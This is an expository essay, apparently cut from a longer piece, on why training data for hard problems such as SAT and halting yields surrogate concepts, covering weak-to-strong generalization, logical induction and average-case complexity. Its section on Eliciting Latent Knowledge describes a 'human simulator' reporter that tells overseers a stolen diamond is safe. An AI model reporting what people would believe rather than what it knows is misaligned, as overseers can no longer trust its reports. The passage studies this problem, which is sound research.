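*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* found that language models' accuracy on random 3-SAT also fell markedly near the threshold. This drop could come from a model that relies on the clause ratio or from one that stops searching too soon. Unsatisfiable formulas with low ratios distinguish these explanations better, because relying on the ratio gives the wrong answer for them. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* tests such formulas at increasing sizes. Both tests measure what a model can do by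 itself, whereas a model that can run code could pass the formula to a conventional solver.

### What a fast generator must leave out

A *generator* is a program that uses random bits to produce an instance together with its correct label. It is fast if it runs in time polynomial in the length of the instance. A generator doesn't need a solver to label formulas correctly. It can produce satisfiable formulas by choosing an assignment and then keeping only random clauses that the assignment satisfies, and unsatisfiable ones by hiding a small contradiction among random clauses, as in NeuroUNSAT's training data.

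Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that no fast generator can produce every instance of an NP-complete problem unless NP = coNP. For SAT, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a fast generator outputs a formula w with the label "unsatisfiable". Let z be the random bits it used.
2. Anyone who has w and z can run the generator again with the same bits and see that it outputs w with this label. The generator's labels are always correct, so w is unsatisfiable.
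3. This check takes polynomial time, and z is short because the generator cannot use more bits than it takes steps. So z is a short certificate that w is unsatisfiable.
4. The same argument works for the label "satisfiable". Every formula the generator can produce therefore has a short certificate for its label, and the task of labelling these formulas is in both NP and coNP.
5. If the generator could produce every formula, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate. SAT would then be in coNP. Every problem in NP reduces to SAT, so NP and coNP would be equal.

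The certificate only has to exist. A learner that sees w without z may have no practical way to recover z.

A similar argument shows that labelling the generated formulas is easier than SAT itself, in the sense that it is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP. Suppose some fast translation turned every SAT formula into a generated one with the same label. Every unsatisfiable formula would again have a short certificate, namely the random bits that generate its translation.

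If NP ≠ coNP, the gap for SAT lies among the unsatisfiable formulas. A generator that chooses the solution first can produce every satisfiable formula, although it favours those with many solutions. It cannot also cover all the unsatisfiable formulas. It must miss infinitely many of them, because if it missed only finitely many, we could add those from a list.

A problem that is "easier" in this sense may still be hard. Deciding whether a number has a divisor below a given limit is also in both NP and coNP, and nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for it on ordinary computers. The theorem doesn't show that the missing formulas are common or that anyone would want to solve them. It also doesn't establish how hard typical instances are, which is a question for average-case complexity.

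### The assumption behind the theorem

Neither P ≠ NP nor NP ≠ coNP had been proved by early December 2026. A proof of NP ≠ coNP would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, every problem in NP would have a fast decision procedure, and swapping its yes and no answers would give one for every problem in coNP, making NP and coNP equal. The generator theorem therefore depends on an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP.

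Aaronson was optimistic about a proof of P ≠ NP partly because of an OpenAI proof that every method of matrix multiplication needs more than a certain number of steps. He had not expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, regards the November proof of Valiant's conjecture about the permanent as a major step but does not think its technique can handle general computation.

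The theorem does not depend on any assumption about how long SAT takes, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October does not affect it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) covers formulas with n variables and clauses of any fixed length, and gives the main factor in the new algorithm's running time as 2 to the power of c · n log log n / √(log n), where c is a constant. This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Earlier 3-SAT algorithms take about 1.31ⁿ steps. Even if c were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the new algorithm would be faster than these only for formulas with more than 2⁵⁰⁰ variables.

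*An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation appeared within a month. The October algorithm does not improve on existing methods for some other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. So exact labels for large, hard instances still take a lot of computation to produce.

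### A test with database queries

Yehuda and colleagues also tested how misleading labels that are easy to produce can be in practice, using *query containment*, an NP-complete problem about databases. Query p is contained in query q if, in every database, each result of p is also a result of q. For example, "pairs of people who follow each other" is contained in "pairs in which the first person follows the second".

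They started with random pairs of queries, about half of them contained, and had the theorem prover Vampire label each pair. They then made 99 more pairs from each labelled pair by applying small changes that cannot alter the label. One such change, merging two variables in p, turns the p in the example into "people who follow themselves", which is still contained in q. This technique, called *data augmentation*, takes very little time and produced 15 million training pairs.

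Five LSTM networks trained on these pairs averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 test pairs produced in the same way from new starting pairs. Yehuda and colleagues then tested the networks on two sets labelled entirely with a solver. The first included all 537,477,120 possible pairs of queries with two conditions each. The networks did much worse on it, even though answering "not contained" every time would have scored above 90%. They did worse still on the second, which had 250,000 random pairs with ten conditions in p and eight in q. About half of those pairs were contained, as in the training data, so a different balance of labels cannot explain the drop.

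The networks had probably learned to recognize traces of the rewriting, which raised their scores on a test set made by the same rewriting. Larger queries may explain some of the drop on the last set, whose pairs were at the top of the size range, but they cannot explain the failure on pairs with two conditions each.

The experiment illustrates ordinary bias in a data set better than it illustrates the theorem. A solver labelled all the two-condition pairs, so a different training set could have included them all. The theorem concerns instances that no fast generator can produce. Augmentation from a fixed set of examples cannot produce them either, because the starting example and the list of rewrites applied to it form a short certificate for the result.

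### Labels from solvers

Yehuda and colleagues claim only that suitable training and test data are hard to obtain, not that networks cannot learn to solve or approximate NP-hard problems. They also note that many applications need only an easier part of a hard problem. For example, one way of matching images by stretching them is NP-complete, yet networks are very good at recognizing images. They suggest that a method that needs only a few examples could use a slow solver to label them, and they see promise in networks with a conventional solver built in.

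NeuroSAT shows why the theorem doesn't determine what a network can learn. Its training formulas had at most 40 variables, but the search it learned solved some formulas with 200. A network that learns a general procedure can apply it to instances that its training data could never include.

NeuroSAT's labels also came from a solver that ran until it had an answer, and the theorem does not cover such labels because the solver can take exponential time. Running the solver to completion was practical because MiniSat settles formulas with 40 variables quickly. For larger formulas near the threshold, a researcher may have to set a time limit and discard the formulas the solver hasn't finished. If the limit is polynomial in the length of the formula, the process is a fast generator and the theorem applies again. The result is even worse than the theorem implies, because the solver itself decides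 every remaining formula in polynomial time. A network trained and tested only on these formulas therefore faces a task that an existing program already does quickly.

A generator can choose a solution first and then build a formula that the solution satisfies. One advantage of this method is that it can produce formulas known to be satisfiable even when any known solver would take far too long to solve them.

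### Training without labels

Reinforcement learning rewards a learner for results and does not need labelled examples, so Yehuda and colleagues exempt it from their theorem. This approach works for satisfiable formulas because a program can count how many clauses a proposed assignment satisfies without knowing whether a full solution exists. Researchers can therefore train a learner on any formula.

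Skenderi and colleagues trained one version of NeuroSAT with this kind of feedback, though without reinforcement learning, and another on solutions that a solver had found. The first version, which used no labels, did much better and is the one in the table above. One likely reason is that a formula can have many solutions, and training on a single one penalizes the network for finding any other. Chess puzzles have the same fault when the test accepts only one of several winning moves.

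The exemption helps much less for unsatisfiable formulas, because a trainer cannot reward the answer "unsatisfiable" without knowing that it is correct. The learner could supply a proof for a program to check, as RAINFALL does for termination. But if NP ≠ coNP, then in any proof format some unsatisfiable formulas have no proof short enough to check in polynomial time. A trainer can still show the learner these formulas, which a fast generator of labelled examples might not produce, but it has no feasible check that would let it reward correct labels.

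## What is learned in place of halting, provability and game value

A formula is satisfiable if a solver finds a solution, but it could be either satisfiable or unsatisfiable if the solver runs out of time. A trainer who records every timeout as "unsatisfiable" therefore labels a different concept, which is whether the solver finds a solution in time. Limits on time, proof length and search depth create similar substitutes for most concepts that are hard to decide.

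### Adding a limit to a concept

| Intended concept | Surrogate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The program halts | It halts within T steps | "No" for programs that halt later |
| The sentence is provable | It has a proof of at most L symbols | "No" for theorems that have only longer proofs |
| The formula is satisfiable | A solver finds a solution within T steps | "No" when solutions are hard to find |
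| The player to move can force a win | A search of depth d favours that player | Both "yes" and "no" can be wrong |
| Every number has property A | Every number up to N has it | "Yes" when the first exception is above N |
| Law A implies law B | No magma with up to k elements refutes it | "Yes" when every counterexample is larger |

Most of these surrogates err in only one direction. A program that halts within T steps does halt, so testing for this can only be wrong when the answer is "no". Bounded provability errs in the same direction as a surrogate for provability, but it is a worse surrogate for truth. If neither a sentence of arithmetic nor its negation has a short proof, the test answers "no" for both, although one of them must be true.

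A depth-d search calculates the value of a position by backward induction, but stops after d moves and uses an estimate for any unfinished game. Errors in the estimates can make the result too high or too low. If the search instead counts every unfinished game as a draw, any win or loss it finds is certain, and only a result of "draw" can be wrong. The number of positions grows quickly with depth. With 30 legal moves per turn, a plain search to depth 6 reaches 729 million positions.

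*Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (Klingler, van der Eyden and colleagues, 2022) defines a *bounded version* of a concept in general. An instance must be a yes-instance of the concept exactly when the bounded version answers "yes" under some limit, and a "yes" must remain a "yes" when the limit rises. Bounded halting and bounded provability meet both conditions. A game search that uses estimates does not, because searching deeper can change a correct "win" to a "draw" and back.

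Learners can also rely on surface features, such as the number of clauses per variable in a SAT formula. Raising a limit far enough corrects any particular mistake in the table, but extra time does not make these features more reliable.

### The cost of bounded halting

To decide whether a program halts within T steps, one can simply run it for T steps. Whether this counts as fast depends on the notation used for T. In *unary* notation, which uses one mark per step, the limit 47,176,870 takes 47,176,870 marks. Running the program then takes time polynomial in the length of the input, so the problem is in P. In binary, the same limit takes only 26 digits, and the running time is exponential in the number of digits.

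Bounded halting is EXPTIME-complete when T is written in binary, a standard result that *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (Bund, Leshem and Medina, 2026) uses as a starting point. Every problem in EXPTIME has a program that answers it within 2 to the power p(n) steps, for some polynomial p and inputs of length n. That program can be changed to halt on a "yes" and loop forever on a "no", with a few extra steps allowed for the change. The original question then becomes whether the new program halts within a limit that takes only about p(n) binary digits to write. A polynomial-time decision procedure for this surrogate problem would therefore solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, which is impossible.

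Some programs can choose between several next steps. Klingler and colleagues show that deciding whether some sequence of choices makes such a program halt within T steps is NP-hard, even when T is written in unary. Other undecidable problems also become NP-complete under a limit. In Post's correspondence problem, each domino has one word on top and another below, and the aim is to line up copies so that both rows spell the same text. No algorithm can always tell whether this is possible, but the problem is NP-complete when the number of copies used is limited.

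### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In a March 1956 letter to John von Neumann, published in English as *The Gödel Letter*, Kurt Gödel considered a bounded form of provability. He described a machine that takes a formula F of first-order logic and a number n, and decides whether F has a proof of n symbols. He defined φ(n) as the largest number of steps the best such machine needs for any formula, and asked how fast φ(n) grows.

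Searching for a proof of n symbols by trying every string of that length takes exponentially many steps. Gödel thought it possible that the number of steps needed, φ(n), grows only in proportion to n or n². If so, a machine could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, even though no algorithm decides provability. Mathematicians would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, thinking further about the problem would be pointless. Gödel in effect proposed bounded provability as a practical substitute for provability.

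Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, dates the letter's rediscovery to around 1989 and calls its question arguably the first formulation of P versus NP. Gödel also stated that φ(n) must grow at least in proportion to n. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved this and showed that bounded provability is NP-complete, even for logic with only "and", "or" and "not". The problem is in NP because the proof itself is the certificate. So φ(n) can be polynomial only if P = NP, and even then the exponent might be too large for the machine to be useful.

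Gödel's substitute is reasonable for someone who wants to know which proofs people will ever find. But the right n depends on how long a proof people and machines can handle, and computers can now check proofs far too long for anyone to read.

### A time limit that works for five states

The rule "halts within 47,176,870 steps" is correct for every two-symbol Turing machine with at most five states. It fails for a six-state machine made by modifying the five-state machine that halts on step 47,176,870. Where the original halts, the new machine enters a sixth state, which halts whatever symbol it reads. The new machine halts one step too late, so the rule misclassifies it as non-halting.

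Complete and correct labels for five-state machines cannot reveal this mistake, because they fit "halts within 47,176,870 steps", "halts within a billion steps" and "halts" equally well. A label for the new machine would rule out only the first. Letting the time limit grow with the number of states would not solve the problem either, because busy beaver numbers eventually exceed every computable limit.

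### Why more labels from the same source do not help

Suppose a labeller with a fixed budget settles some instances correctly and discards the rest. A rule could copy the labeller's procedure and answer "no" whenever the budget runs out.

1. On every instance that the labeller settles, the copy gives the correct answer.
2. Every training example comes from those instances, so the copy and the intended concept both fit the training data perfectly.
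3. The same is true of any test set from the same labeller, however large.
4. The labels therefore cannot determine whether the learner follows the concept or the copy. What it does on the discarded instances depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit equally well.

If the labeller only runs programs and discards those that time out, every remaining label is "halts", so the rule "every program halts" fits them as perfectly as the correct concept does. If the labeller instead records timeouts as "runs forever", the rule "halts before the timeout" fits the labels better than the correct concept, which disagrees with them on every program that halts after the timeout.

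No learner can correctly decide whether every program halts, because no algorithm can. Inductive bias can only determine which surrogate the learner adopts, and some surrogates are correct on many more programs than others. A learner with much less computing power than the labeller may be unable to copy the labeller, and will then have to use a rule that takes less computation.

### The human simulator

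*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the same problem with people as the labellers. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and one of its components, the *predictor*, predicts what a camera will show. The researchers want to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using what the predictor has inferred. They can supply reliable training answers only for simple situations that people fully understand.

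Two reporters would fit those answers. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers in training, but if a thief secretly replaces the camera's picture, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Any mistakes in the human labels make the human simulator fit the training data better than the direct translator, just as recording timeouts as "runs forever" makes a copy of the labeller fit better.

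Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training favor the direct translator, and look for a case in which each fails. Penalizing computation could favor simulating a person instead, because translating a large enough predictor might take more computation. But they leave open whether training questions could be made hard enough that the simulation would take more. If training instead penalized answers that conflict across similar situations, a bad reporter could learn to give answers that merely look consistent. They suspect that this is always possible, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth.

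A later proposal rewarded reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to select a story that fits the video.

The comparison with halting is limited because the predictor in the vault example already contains information about the missing diamond, which gives the reporter a correct answer to translate. A network that has never worked out whether the Antihydra machine halts contains no such answer. Better reporting could reveal what a network has worked out, but it could not determine whether the machine halts.

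### A recovered gap of 1

The performance gap recovered (PGR) depends on the performance of a strong ceiling model, which is trained on "correct" labels. If a budget-limited labeller supplied those labels, the ceiling model has also learned a surrogate for the concept.

Suppose an experimenter runs 1,000 programs for up to a million steps. Of these, 600 halt within 100 steps, another 200 halt later, and 200 are still running at the end. The supervisor labels a program as halting only if it halts within 100 steps, so it scores 80% when the experimenter treats the million-step results as correct. If the student and the ceiling both match all the million-step results, they score 100% and PGR is 1. But any of the 200 unfinished programs might halt later, so the student's true accuracy about halting could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

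Discarding the unfinished programs makes the labels correct but doesn't solve the problem. On the remaining 800 programs, the supervisor scores 75%, while a student that uses the million-step limit and a student that always answers "halts" both score 100%. With a ceiling of 100%, both students have a PGR of 1, yet they disagree about every discarded program.

The research group EleutherAI tested weak-to-strong training on 21 language data sets, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The larger model beat its supervisor on all 21, but attempts to improve it further mostly failed. EleutherAI concludes that people supervising a superhuman model would still need to check that it had generalized as intended, using something more reliable than ordinary human labels. For halting, that could be a proof, but some programs run forever even though the usual axioms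 can't prove that they do.

### When students do better than their labels

There are now several theorems about when a student can be more accurate than its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the *misfit*, the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

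where both errors are also average squared differences, measured from the truth.

A geometric example shows why. Suppose each possible rule is a point on a plane, and the student can only learn rules on the horizontal axis. The truth is at (0, 0) and the supervisor's rule is at (3, 4). A student trained to match the supervisor learns the nearest rule available to it, (3, 0). The supervisor's squared error is 25, the student's is 9, and the misfit, which is the squared distance between their rules, is 16. The student is more accurate than the supervisor because it cannot reproduce the vertical part of the supervisor's error.

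The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, and that it can also represent any weighted average of two rules it can represent. No bounded learner meets the first assumption for halting on all programs. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version without the first assumption, but it adds error terms that become small only if the student can get close to the truth and has many examples. If the student can copy the labeller exactly, the misfit is 0 and the theorem guarantees no improvement.

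*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumption about weighted averages. It finds that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when the student learns something close to an average over possible teachers. Averaging would not correct errors caused by a time limit that every teacher shares.

How much a student can improve on its teacher depends on the setting. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse simple two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth reduces the student's to about a hundredth. They also identify conditions under which the improvement is smaller or absent.

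Extra width is only one possible advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists others from earlier theories, such as stronger penalties on complicated rules and stopping training early, and adds a case in which the student and teacher have equal capacity but the student sees too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found that, with plentiful data, a student can correct wrong labels early in training and then get worse if training continues.

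In most of these explanations, the student outperforms the supervisor because something prevents it from copying the supervisor's mistakes. Such explanations are less promising when the mistakes come from a time limit, because "run the program for T steps" is a simple rule that a learner able to run code could easily copy. A small network could not carry out a million steps, so it might do better or worse than the labeller, depending on what it learned instead.

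Shin, Cooper and Sala, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, offer a more hopeful explanation. Some examples contain both an easy pattern that the supervisor recognizes and a hard pattern that only the student can learn. The supervisor labels these examples correctly, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. For halting, a loop that counts down from 10 might be such an example. A supervisor that runs programs up to a time limit sees the loop stop almost at once, while the student could notice that the counter always falls. The student could then tell that a loop counting down from a trillion also halts, although the supervisor would time out.

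### Proofs beyond the labels

A learner that understands the definition of halting can prove that the countdown loop starting at a trillion stops, rather than just noticing that falling counters usually go with the label "halts". A checker can confirm the proof without running the loop. The argument about copying the labeller does not apply here, because the proof provides evidence that is not in the labels.

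If such a learner answers "unknown" whenever it finds no proof, it no longer makes an error when its budget runs out. This is probably the best reply to the worry about surrogates, though it leaves the unproved instances undecided.

Training has to encourage the answer "unknown", however. Unless wrong answers cost more than abstaining, a learner will score best by always guessing.

### Guesses that are eventually right

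Another approach is to require only that a learner's guesses eventually become correct. In 1965, E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently studied procedures that may change their answers. A simple one works for halting. It guesses "runs forever", runs the program, and changes the guess to "halts" if the program stops. For every program, the guess changes at most once and ends up permanently correct. Computability theorists call this deciding a concept *in the limit*.

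After T steps, the guess is only the answer to "does the program halt within T steps?" Nobody can tell in general when the guess has changed for the last time, because a computable deadline for that change would let us decide whether any program halts.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes the same method for provability. The method gives every sentence probability 0 at first, lists all proofs, and raises a sentence's probability to 1 when its proof appears. No procedure that revises its guesses can eventually settle on the right answer about the truth of every sentence of arithmetic. If one could, a formula of arithmetic could define truth as "the guesses eventually stay at yes", which Tarski proved impossible. Nor can any such procedure eventually settle on the right answer, for every program, about whether it halts on all inputs.

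### Prices for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* aims to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical sentences before a proof arrives. It treats each sentence as a share worth $1 if true and nothing if false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Each day, a slow process publishes more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the current prices.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem appears, every share is certainly worth $1. The trader has risked only a finite amount, and its total profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. They calculate these losses and gains by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems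 published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. An efficient trader computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and its trades vary continuously with the prices. Without continuity, a sentence such as "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" could make it impossible to set prices. A trader could buy the sentence at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so it would trade at every price. If its trades change gradually, it neither buys nor sells at some price near 50 cents.

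Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices. Each day, it combines a growing list of efficient traders into one, limiting how much each can lose and giving later traders less weight. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and the chosen prices prevent that.

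The resulting probabilities can become accurate long before proofs are available. Suppose a fast program writes out one theorem per day, and the proofs are so long that they appear much later. The probability that the market gives to the nth theorem on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting by buying shares in these theorems at low prices and waiting for the proofs. Similarly, if the fast program writes out programs that all halt, the probability of halting approaches 1, however long they run. If the programs provably run forever, this probability approaches 0.

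Programs that run forever but cannot be proved to do so are different. One example is the 215-state machine that halts only if set theory is inconsistent. If set theory is consistent, a logical inductor based on it always leaves some probability that the machine halts. But it learns not to expect this soon: for any computable function f, its probability on day n that the machine halts within f(n) steps approaches 0.

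These guarantees don't cover any particular day. If all the prices on day 23 were replaced with zeros, the market would still be a logical inductor. No computable function can bound how long each provable sentence's price takes to get close to 1, since such a bound would give a decision procedure for provability. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical, uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how quickly its probabilities improve.

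A logical inductor also learns from a source that eventually publishes every provable sentence. Its early confidence is justified because wrong prices would eventually cost it money. A labeller that stops permanently after T steps never corrects such errors, so the inductor's guarantees don't extend to a learner trained on one fixed set of that labeller's labels.

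## Hard in the worst case and hard on average

A proof that a problem is hard usually shows that every fast algorithm fails on some instances. These could be half of all instances or one in a trillion. If they are that rare, a learner with limited computing power could still get nearly every instance right. *Average-case complexity* is the study of how hard problems are on typical instances.

### A problem and a distribution

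Which instances are typical depends on where they come from. In 1986 Leonid Levin therefore paired each problem with a *distribution*, which gives every instance a probability. Theorists mostly study *samplable* distributions, whose instances a fast program can generate from random bits. According to *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008), Levin observed that many NP-hard problems might be easy for most inputs, or for most inputs that matter in practice.

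An average running time can be misleading. Suppose an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 1/2ⁿ of the instances of length n, and n steps on the rest. The average is about n + 1. On a slower machine that squares every running time, the average exceeds 2ⁿ, although the algorithm is still fast on nearly every instance. Levin solved this by averaging a small fixed power of the running time, such as its square root. An algorithm runs in *average polynomial time* if the average of some such power grows at most linearly with n.

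*Average-Case Complexity*, a survey by Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan, distinguishes two kinds of algorithm that succeed on most instances. An *errorless heuristic* may answer "unknown" on a small share of instances but is never wrong. Other heuristics always answer but may be wrong on a small share of instances. In both cases the user chooses the share δ, and the running time may grow polynomially with the input size n and with 1/δ.

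An algorithm that runs in average polynomial time gives an errorless heuristic, because we can stop it after a suitable time limit and answer "unknown". Conversely, we can run an errorless heuristic with smaller and smaller values of δ until it gives an answer.

Being right most of the time can be much easier than never being wrong. For large random 3-SAT formulas well above the satisfiability threshold, the answer "unsatisfiable" is almost always correct and takes no computation. An errorless heuristic would have to rule out a solution for most of these formulas, which takes standard solvers exponential time. Trained networks normally do only the easier task of being right most of the time.

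### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that fit what mathematicians had proved about NP.

| World | How hard NP problems are | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy on every instance | Almost none |
| Heuristica | Hard on some instances, but easy on average for every samplable distribution | Almost none |
| Pessiland | Hard on average, but no fast program generates hard instances together with their solutions | Almost none |
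| Minicrypt | Fast programs can generate hard instances with solutions | Encryption between people who already share a secret key |
| Cryptomania | As in Minicrypt | Also encryption between strangers, using public keys |

Pessiland would be a bad place to train a learner because, although hard instances would be common, whenever a fast program generated instances together with their solutions, another fast program could solve most of them.

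Nobody has proved which world we live in, or even ruled out Heuristica. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question for the *polynomial hierarchy*, which extends NP by allowing a fixed number of switches between "there is" and "for every". Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then every one can be solved in 2 to the power O(n/log n) steps even in the worst case. That is faster than trying all 2ⁿ possibilities but far from polynomial.

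Goldberg and colleagues also show that if the hierarchy is easy on average, an algorithm can decide an instance x in about 2ᵈ steps, ignoring smaller factors. Here d is the length of the shortest fast program that prints x, minus the length of the shortest program that prints x at any speed. The fast program may look up answers to a problem in the hierarchy. A random x has no short program of either kind, so d is small. An instance could remain hard only if it has a short description that takes a long time to turn back into the instance.

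Ruling out a Heuristica for the hierarchy is provably equivalent to improving a method for estimating program lengths. The existing method distinguishes strings that a short program can print in t steps from strings that no similarly short program can print even in polynomially more time. The improved method would have to work when the longer time is only t plus a polynomial in the string's length. No proof that such a method exists can rely only on arguments that would still work if all programs had access to the same arbitrary source of extra answers.

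### Recovering one permanent from random ones

The permanent of a matrix is nearly as hard to compute on average as in the worst case. The permanent of a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc, which is the determinant with a plus sign instead of a minus. For an n×n matrix, it is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. A 13×13 matrix has more than six billion such products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Valiant proved in 1979 that computing permanents is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

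Suppose we want the remainder when the permanent of the matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), is divided by the prime 11. We have a program that is right for most matrices but may be wrong for A. Richard Lipton showed in 1991 how to use the program anyway. We choose a random matrix R, say with rows (2, 1) and (3, 5), compute A + R, A + 2R and A + 3R, replace every entry by its remainder after division by 11, and run the program on the three resulting matrices.

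| Matrix | First row | Second row | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + R | 3, 3 | 6, 9 | 1 |
| A + 2R | 5, 4 | 9, 3 | 7 |
| A + 3R | 7, 5 | 1, 8 | 6 |

Let f(t) be the permanent of A + tR. Each product in it contains two entries, so f is a quadratic in t, and three values determine it. For every quadratic, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). This gives 3 − 21 + 6 = −12, which has the same remainder as 10. Computed directly, the permanent of A is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10.

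This method is a *random self-reduction*. Because R is random, each of the three matrices is equally likely to be any matrix, so the program's errors cannot be concentrated on the ones we need. For an n×n matrix, the method uses n + 1 random matrices and a prime above n + 1. If the program is wrong on at most 1/(3(n + 1)) of all matrices, all n + 1 answers are right with probability at least 2/3. Repeating this with new choices of R and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

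A network that was right for 99.9% of random 100×100 matrices could therefore be used to compute the permanent of every 100×100 matrix. If no fast randomized algorithm works for every matrix, then every fast algorithm must fail on more than about one n×n matrix in 3n. Later methods use error-correcting codes and work even if the program is right for only a small share of matrices.

It is still an assumption that ordinary programs cannot compute permanents quickly, because the proof of Valiant's conjecture does not cover programs that work with individual binary digits.

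Satisfiability probably has no similar reduction. Lipton's reduction chooses all its questions before any is answered. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow, and later Bogdanov and Trevisan, proved that if an NP-complete problem had a worst-case to average-case reduction of this kind, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a fixed number of switches between "there exists" and "for all". Most complexity theorists think the hierarchy doesn't collapse.

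### Random lattices and the November 2026 results

Cryptographers choose keys at random, so they need problems that are hard on average. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found one by linking random instances of one lattice problem to the hardest instances of another. The random problem starts with many random lists of n numbers. The task is to choose small multiples of the lists, not all of them zero, and add or subtract them so that the total in every position is a multiple of a fixed number q. Ajtai proved that any algorithm that solves a reasonable share of these problems can approximate the length of the shortest non-zero vector in every lattice.

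This approximation is too rough to be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, so Ajtai's theorem does not rule out Heuristica. The theorem shows that random instances are as hard as the worst ones, but it does not prove that the worst ones are hard.

Many practical systems use *structured* lattices, in which a short list of numbers generates the whole lattice by a repeating pattern. This makes keys smaller, but the worst-case guarantee covers only lattices with the same structure. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by Claude, for some problems on structured lattices. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* lists variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE among them. These involve systems of linear equations with small random errors and coefficients that follow a pattern. If the problems grow in a certain way, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial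 time, which is only slightly more than polynomial.

The algorithm doesn't threaten the systems now in use. According to Root.cz, a panel of cryptographers judged that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for encryption and signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

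IT之家's *松口气：21 位顶尖专家评估 Anthropic 量子加密研究* (2026) adds that the research produced no better attack for ordinary computers and no stronger quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Ajtai's original theorem concerns unstructured lattices, so the research does not weaken the assumption behind it. There is now less reason to believe that structured lattices are as hard for quantum computers as unstructured ones.

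### Machines that fall off the tape

No algorithm decides halting for every program, but Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that an algorithm can decide it for nearly all programs on one kind of Turing machine. The machine's tape has a left edge, where the head starts, and the machine breaks down if the head moves past the edge.

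If every entry in an n-state table is chosen at random, half of the machines move left on the first step and immediately fall off the edge of the tape. Another eighth move right, then left twice, and fall off on the third step. As long as a machine keeps entering new states, each move is a new coin flip, so the head makes a random walk. A random walk that continues long enough almost certainly crosses the edge. A large machine typically takes around √n steps before it repeats a state, so the share of machines that fall off before repeating one approaches 100% as n grows.

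The algorithm runs each machine until it halts, falls off the edge of its tape or repeats a state, and answers "unknown" in the last case. This takes at most about n steps for a machine with n states, and the algorithm is never wrong. But it answers "unknown" for nearly all machines that do any substantial computation, so we learn almost nothing about halting from it. The argument also fails for the busy beaver machines, because their tape has no edge.

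Alexander Rybalov proved in 2007 that the share of unknowns cannot shrink exponentially fast for any such algorithm. Adding unused states with arbitrary table entries to a k-state machine M, until it has n states, produces a copy that behaves exactly like M. Each of M's 2k table entries has 4(n + 1) possible values, so these copies make up 1/(4(n + 1))²ᵏ of all n-state machines. For fixed k, this share shrinks only polynomially as n grows. If the share of unknowns shrank exponentially, the algorithm would have to settle some copy of M for large enough n. We could then decide whether any machine M halts by running the algorithm on larger and larger copies until it settled one.

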